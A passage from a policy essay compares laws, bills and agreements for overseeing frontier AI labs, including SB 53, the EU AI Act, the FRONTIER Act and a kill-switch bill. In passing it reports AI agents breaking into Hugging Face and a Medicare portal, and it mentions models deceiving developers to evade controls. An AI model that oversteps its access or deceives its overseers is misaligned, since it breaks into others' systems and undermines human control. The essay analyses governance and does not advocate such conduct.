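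- **Demanding confidential information.** Officials can get test results and messages that a lab would never publish, provided they know what to ask for.
- **Inspecting.** Officials examine the lab's systems and records themselves, so the lab does not choose what they see. Bank examiners have this power.
- **Halting.** Officials can stop the lab from training, using or releasing a model.

| Instrument | Publication | Confidential information | Inspection | Halting | Penalty | Start |
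|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Safety framework, release reports | Summaries of internal risk, incident reports | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | As in California | As in California, plus registration | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| **EU AI Act** | Summary of training data | Yes | Yes, officials can test a model | Can take a model off the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
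| **White House accord** | No | No | No | No | None | September 2026 |
| **Federal Trade Commission Act** | No | Yes, by subpoena | No | Can order an end to a deceptive or unfair practice | Mostly for breaking an earlier order | Long in force |
| **US export controls** | No | Export records | No | Can cut off foreign nationals | Civil and criminal | Long in force, applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026 |

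### State laws and the EU

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules, as Kwon and Casper point out. A large developer must publish its safety framework, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also makes large developers register every two years, so officials will know which companies the law covers.

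These deadlines would probably have made little difference to the incidents of 2026. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

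The EU AI Act is the only law in the table that provides all four powers. The European Commission can demand documents from a lab, test its model, and require the lab to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

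The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, while a lab with $50 billion in worldwide revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, a release would earn a lab $20 billion, so it would still come out ahead financially after paying either fine. Bad publicity might cost it more than either one.

No frontier lab seems to have paid a penalty under any of these three laws. That is weak evidence that the labs are complying, because New York's law has not taken effect and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August.

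The state laws may not last. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, found it virtually identical in substance to a leaked draft that he calls aggressive and controversial. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an act of Congress can override one, and two of the current proposals would do so. In mid-November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale was still advising AI companies to check their commitments against state law (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

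### A model that never leaves the lab

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a proposed federal law as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in how these laws and rules treat internal deployment. A lab could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and use it only to design and run its own AI experiments.

The first gap is that the law may not clearly cover such a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a lab to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". If thirty researchers try the model for two weeks and three hundred come to depend on it over the next two months, the lab decides when its use became extensive. The federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban labs from deploying a model without complying with it. But it defines deployment as giving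 access to someone outside the company, so the ban would never apply to this model.

In Europe, whether the Act covers a lab's internal models depends on how one reads it. Kwon and Casper think it probably covers most of them, because a company can put a system into service "for own use". They rely partly on Recital 97, an explanatory passage that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system in service. However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could claim this exemption for its research model, though the Commission could reply that research is essential to the lab's next product.

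The second gap is timing. Suppose the lab assesses the model in January. In February, staff train it further every day on the company's own code, connect it to new tools and let it start other agents. By March it may be able to do much more than it could in January. But each change was small, and the lab decides which changes are large enough to disclose. Officials will eventually receive the quarterly summary, but not the test results behind it.

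The third gap is that officials cannot demand records about a model they have never heard of, and they may need those records to show that the law covers it. Kwon and Casper find this circularity most clearly in the federal proposal, which would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model weights, but only from companies it already knew to ask. New York's register will list the lab but not the model. An honest lab would presumably mention the model in its next quarterly summary to California, so this gap matters most when a lab wants to conceal one.

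Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a common reporting standard to narrow the information gap. They want CAISI, the federal center for AI standards, to set up a task force that would quickly write a first version. Labs would report to the government under the standard, or include the same measures in the reports that state laws already require. This would make figures from different labs comparable, but officials would still rely on the labs to report them accurately.

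### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. The signatories, as listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

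1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

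The design is sensible, and large banks organize their controls in much the same way. The fourth commitment would probably have the least effect at Meta and xAI, where the founder can replace the directors.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, but the accord is not legally binding. If a company hires a friendly auditor, shows the auditor one product and ignores the findings, no agency can fine it for breaking the accord and no court can order another audit. The public might never find out, since Mascellino describes no commitment to publish what the auditors report. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

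A voluntary promise can create legal risk. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments, and to confirm that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a lab announced that it had an independent auditor when it did not, it would have made a false statement to customers and investors, and older laws cover some false statements.

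### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate almost any American company for unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

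A subpoena can obtain the records that outsiders most often lack, such as those showing when executives learned of an incident and what they were telling customers at the time, though it does not establish that anyone broke the law. Anthropic let METR compare the company's public and private risk reports, but the FTC can demand both versions without the company's permission.

The FTC's power over deceptive statements is limited because it exists to protect customers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A false claim that a chatbot keeps conversations private clearly meets that definition. A misleading figure for how much AI speeds up a lab's research fits it poorly, because hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for that reason. If a lab says nothing about its internal models, the FTC has few statements to test.

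### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would go much further. According to Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a lab's duties would grow with its size:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases a model, and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.
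- A developer with revenues above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and an independent audit every year.
- A developer with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to retain a licensed verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time.

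If the verification organization decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and each renewal would require a new finding. A lab that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 90 days could therefore cost up to $900 million, which a lab might be willing to pay to protect a $20 billion release. Criminal charges for willful violations would probably deter executives more.

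The bill would fix two of the problems with the state laws. It explicitly covers internal use, and its definition of a critical safety incident, as Trahan summarizes it, includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

But because the thresholds are based on revenue, a lab that raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing, and used its models only for its own research would need neither a published framework nor an audit. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but apparently not lower them. The commerce secretary could still halt such a lab's model, but would have few ways of learning that the model existed. SB 53 has a similar gap, because its strictest duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

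ARI, an advocacy group, also objects that the bill lets the developer make the initial decision to release a risky model by weighing the benefits against the risk. For the largest labs, a verification organization would check the result. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the new office no funding or hiring authority, yet requires it to write its most important rules within 180 days. Congress could easily fix that, but otherwise the office would have little ability to use its powers.

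The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that officials could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. That definition fits the breach at Hugging Face well, but it would not cover a chief executive who secretly used a model to gain power, because the model would be doing what its developer intended.

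*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a third approach, a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act would also override some state laws. The July version bars states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, and Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. It exempts general laws, protections for minors and rules for the people who use AI. Trahan has since revised the clause. ARI objected that the July version's ban on state rules would never expire, so states could not adopt stronger rules even if Congress passed weak ones and never updated them.

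### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

In November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier labs in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

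Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Sacks's own interests don't make the charge wrong, and three questions help to test it.

A fixed compliance cost could protect the largest companies because it takes a smaller share of their revenue. If complying cost every lab $50 million a year, a lab that earns $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, while one that earns $100 million would spend half. The effect of the waiting period is harder to judge because it depends on the wording. If the period applied only to models stronger than any that already exist, the leading lab would wait while its rivals caught up. If each lab had to wait before using its own next model, all labs would slow down equally and the leader would keep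 its lead. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so outsiders could use the wording of this clause to judge whether the rule favors it.

A rule that spares small companies is less likely to result from regulatory capture, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act spare them from the heaviest duties. A bill that exempted models already in use would be more suspicious, as would labs supporting federal rules only when those rules replaced stricter state ones.

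Independent experts support much of the plan. ARI thinks the FRONTIER Act leaves too much to the labs. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Neither group sells AI models. Apollo and METR also support deeper access, though they could gain work from it. There is less evidence that independent experts want the 60-to-90-day wait.

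The charge therefore looks fairly weak for the outline as a whole, because most of it would bind Anthropic and has support from people who would not profit from it. The charge may become stronger once there is a bill. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from a law and economics center, warns that even a voluntary review can favor established companies if it relies on classified benchmarks. New companies would struggle to prepare for such a review because they could not read the benchmarks.

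### When officials misuse their powers

A government could use its power to stop dangerous models against a model owned by the president's critics. Events in the summer of 2026 made this worry less theoretical.

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary program for testing frontier models. Section 3(c) said that nothing in the order authorized mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called this the order's most important clause. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in July.

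In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for its voluntary program but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. The center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, but people with different politics have made much the same argument. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the program as involuntary in practice, and ICLE warned at the start that the program could become a licensing system.

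The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of how officials could abuse control over model releases. They could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could also secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The power to block a lab's products would also help a president pressure the lab into building an AI with a secret loyalty.

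The center concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so officials had a possible motive other than safety. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the order was motivated by safety or by that fight.

The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against this. Each emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could get a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. The 45-day limit on provisional orders is a reasonable compromise because it would let officials act before proving their case while limiting how long they had to prove it.

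The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as ordinary national security. The Center for American Progress proposes closing this loophole by requiring disclosure and court review whatever legal authority the government uses, and perhaps by letting Congress overturn a restriction.

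The Constitution may also limit what the government can stop. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the release of open models, or access to models over the internet, would be a prior restraint, which means blocking speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow this. An order to stop running a model inside a lab looks less like a restriction on speech, so it might survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on release.

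Officials can misuse inspections too. An official who knew what an unreleased model could do might trade on the information or pass it to a favored company. Recording who sees which files would help, as would separating inspectors from those who can order a halt.

### What each approach needs to know

Governments can regulate labs through fixed rules, licenses, liability or continuous supervision. The choice depends largely on how much officials can find out, and when.

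Fixed rules require the least information about a particular lab. An official can easily check whether a company published its framework or reported an incident within 72 hours. But legislators have to know in advance which actions matter. Those who tied rules to a model's release did not anticipate how much labs would do with models they never released.

A license requires far more, because officials must decide whether a model is safe enough before the lab may use it. They would need the test results and the expertise to interpret them. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company's July models had crossed a warning threshold, even with extensive private data. An official with less data and a deadline would probably do worse. They might also refuse too often to avoid blame for a disaster, or approve too often to avoid blame for a delay. A license would also have to apply from the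 start of training or internal use, because one required only for release would not cover the model in the earlier example.

Under liability law, a government needs no information about a lab until harm occurs. A court must then establish what caused the harm and whether the lab took reasonable care, and it can compel the lab to produce records. Liability works badly if investigators can't tell, for example, whose AI agent broke into a system, or if the lab can't pay for the damage.

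Supervision requires regular information, but officials do not have to know in advance what to look for. A supervisor who visits every week might notice that a research model has gained new permissions, or that the people who used to review its work have moved to other projects. The supervisor needs technical skill and the independence to report bad news, and someone has to act on the report in time, which did not happen at Silicon Valley Bank.

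Supervision seems the best fit for a model that never leaves the lab. It would need fixed rules requiring the lab to tell supervisors that the model exists, along with a narrow power to halt it. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this design for the largest labs. Its main weakness is that private verification organizations would do most of the supervising, and each lab would hire its own, so it could pick a lenient one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether these organizations were independent of the AI industry, but Trahan's summary of the bill mentions no power for the office to assign a lab a different one.
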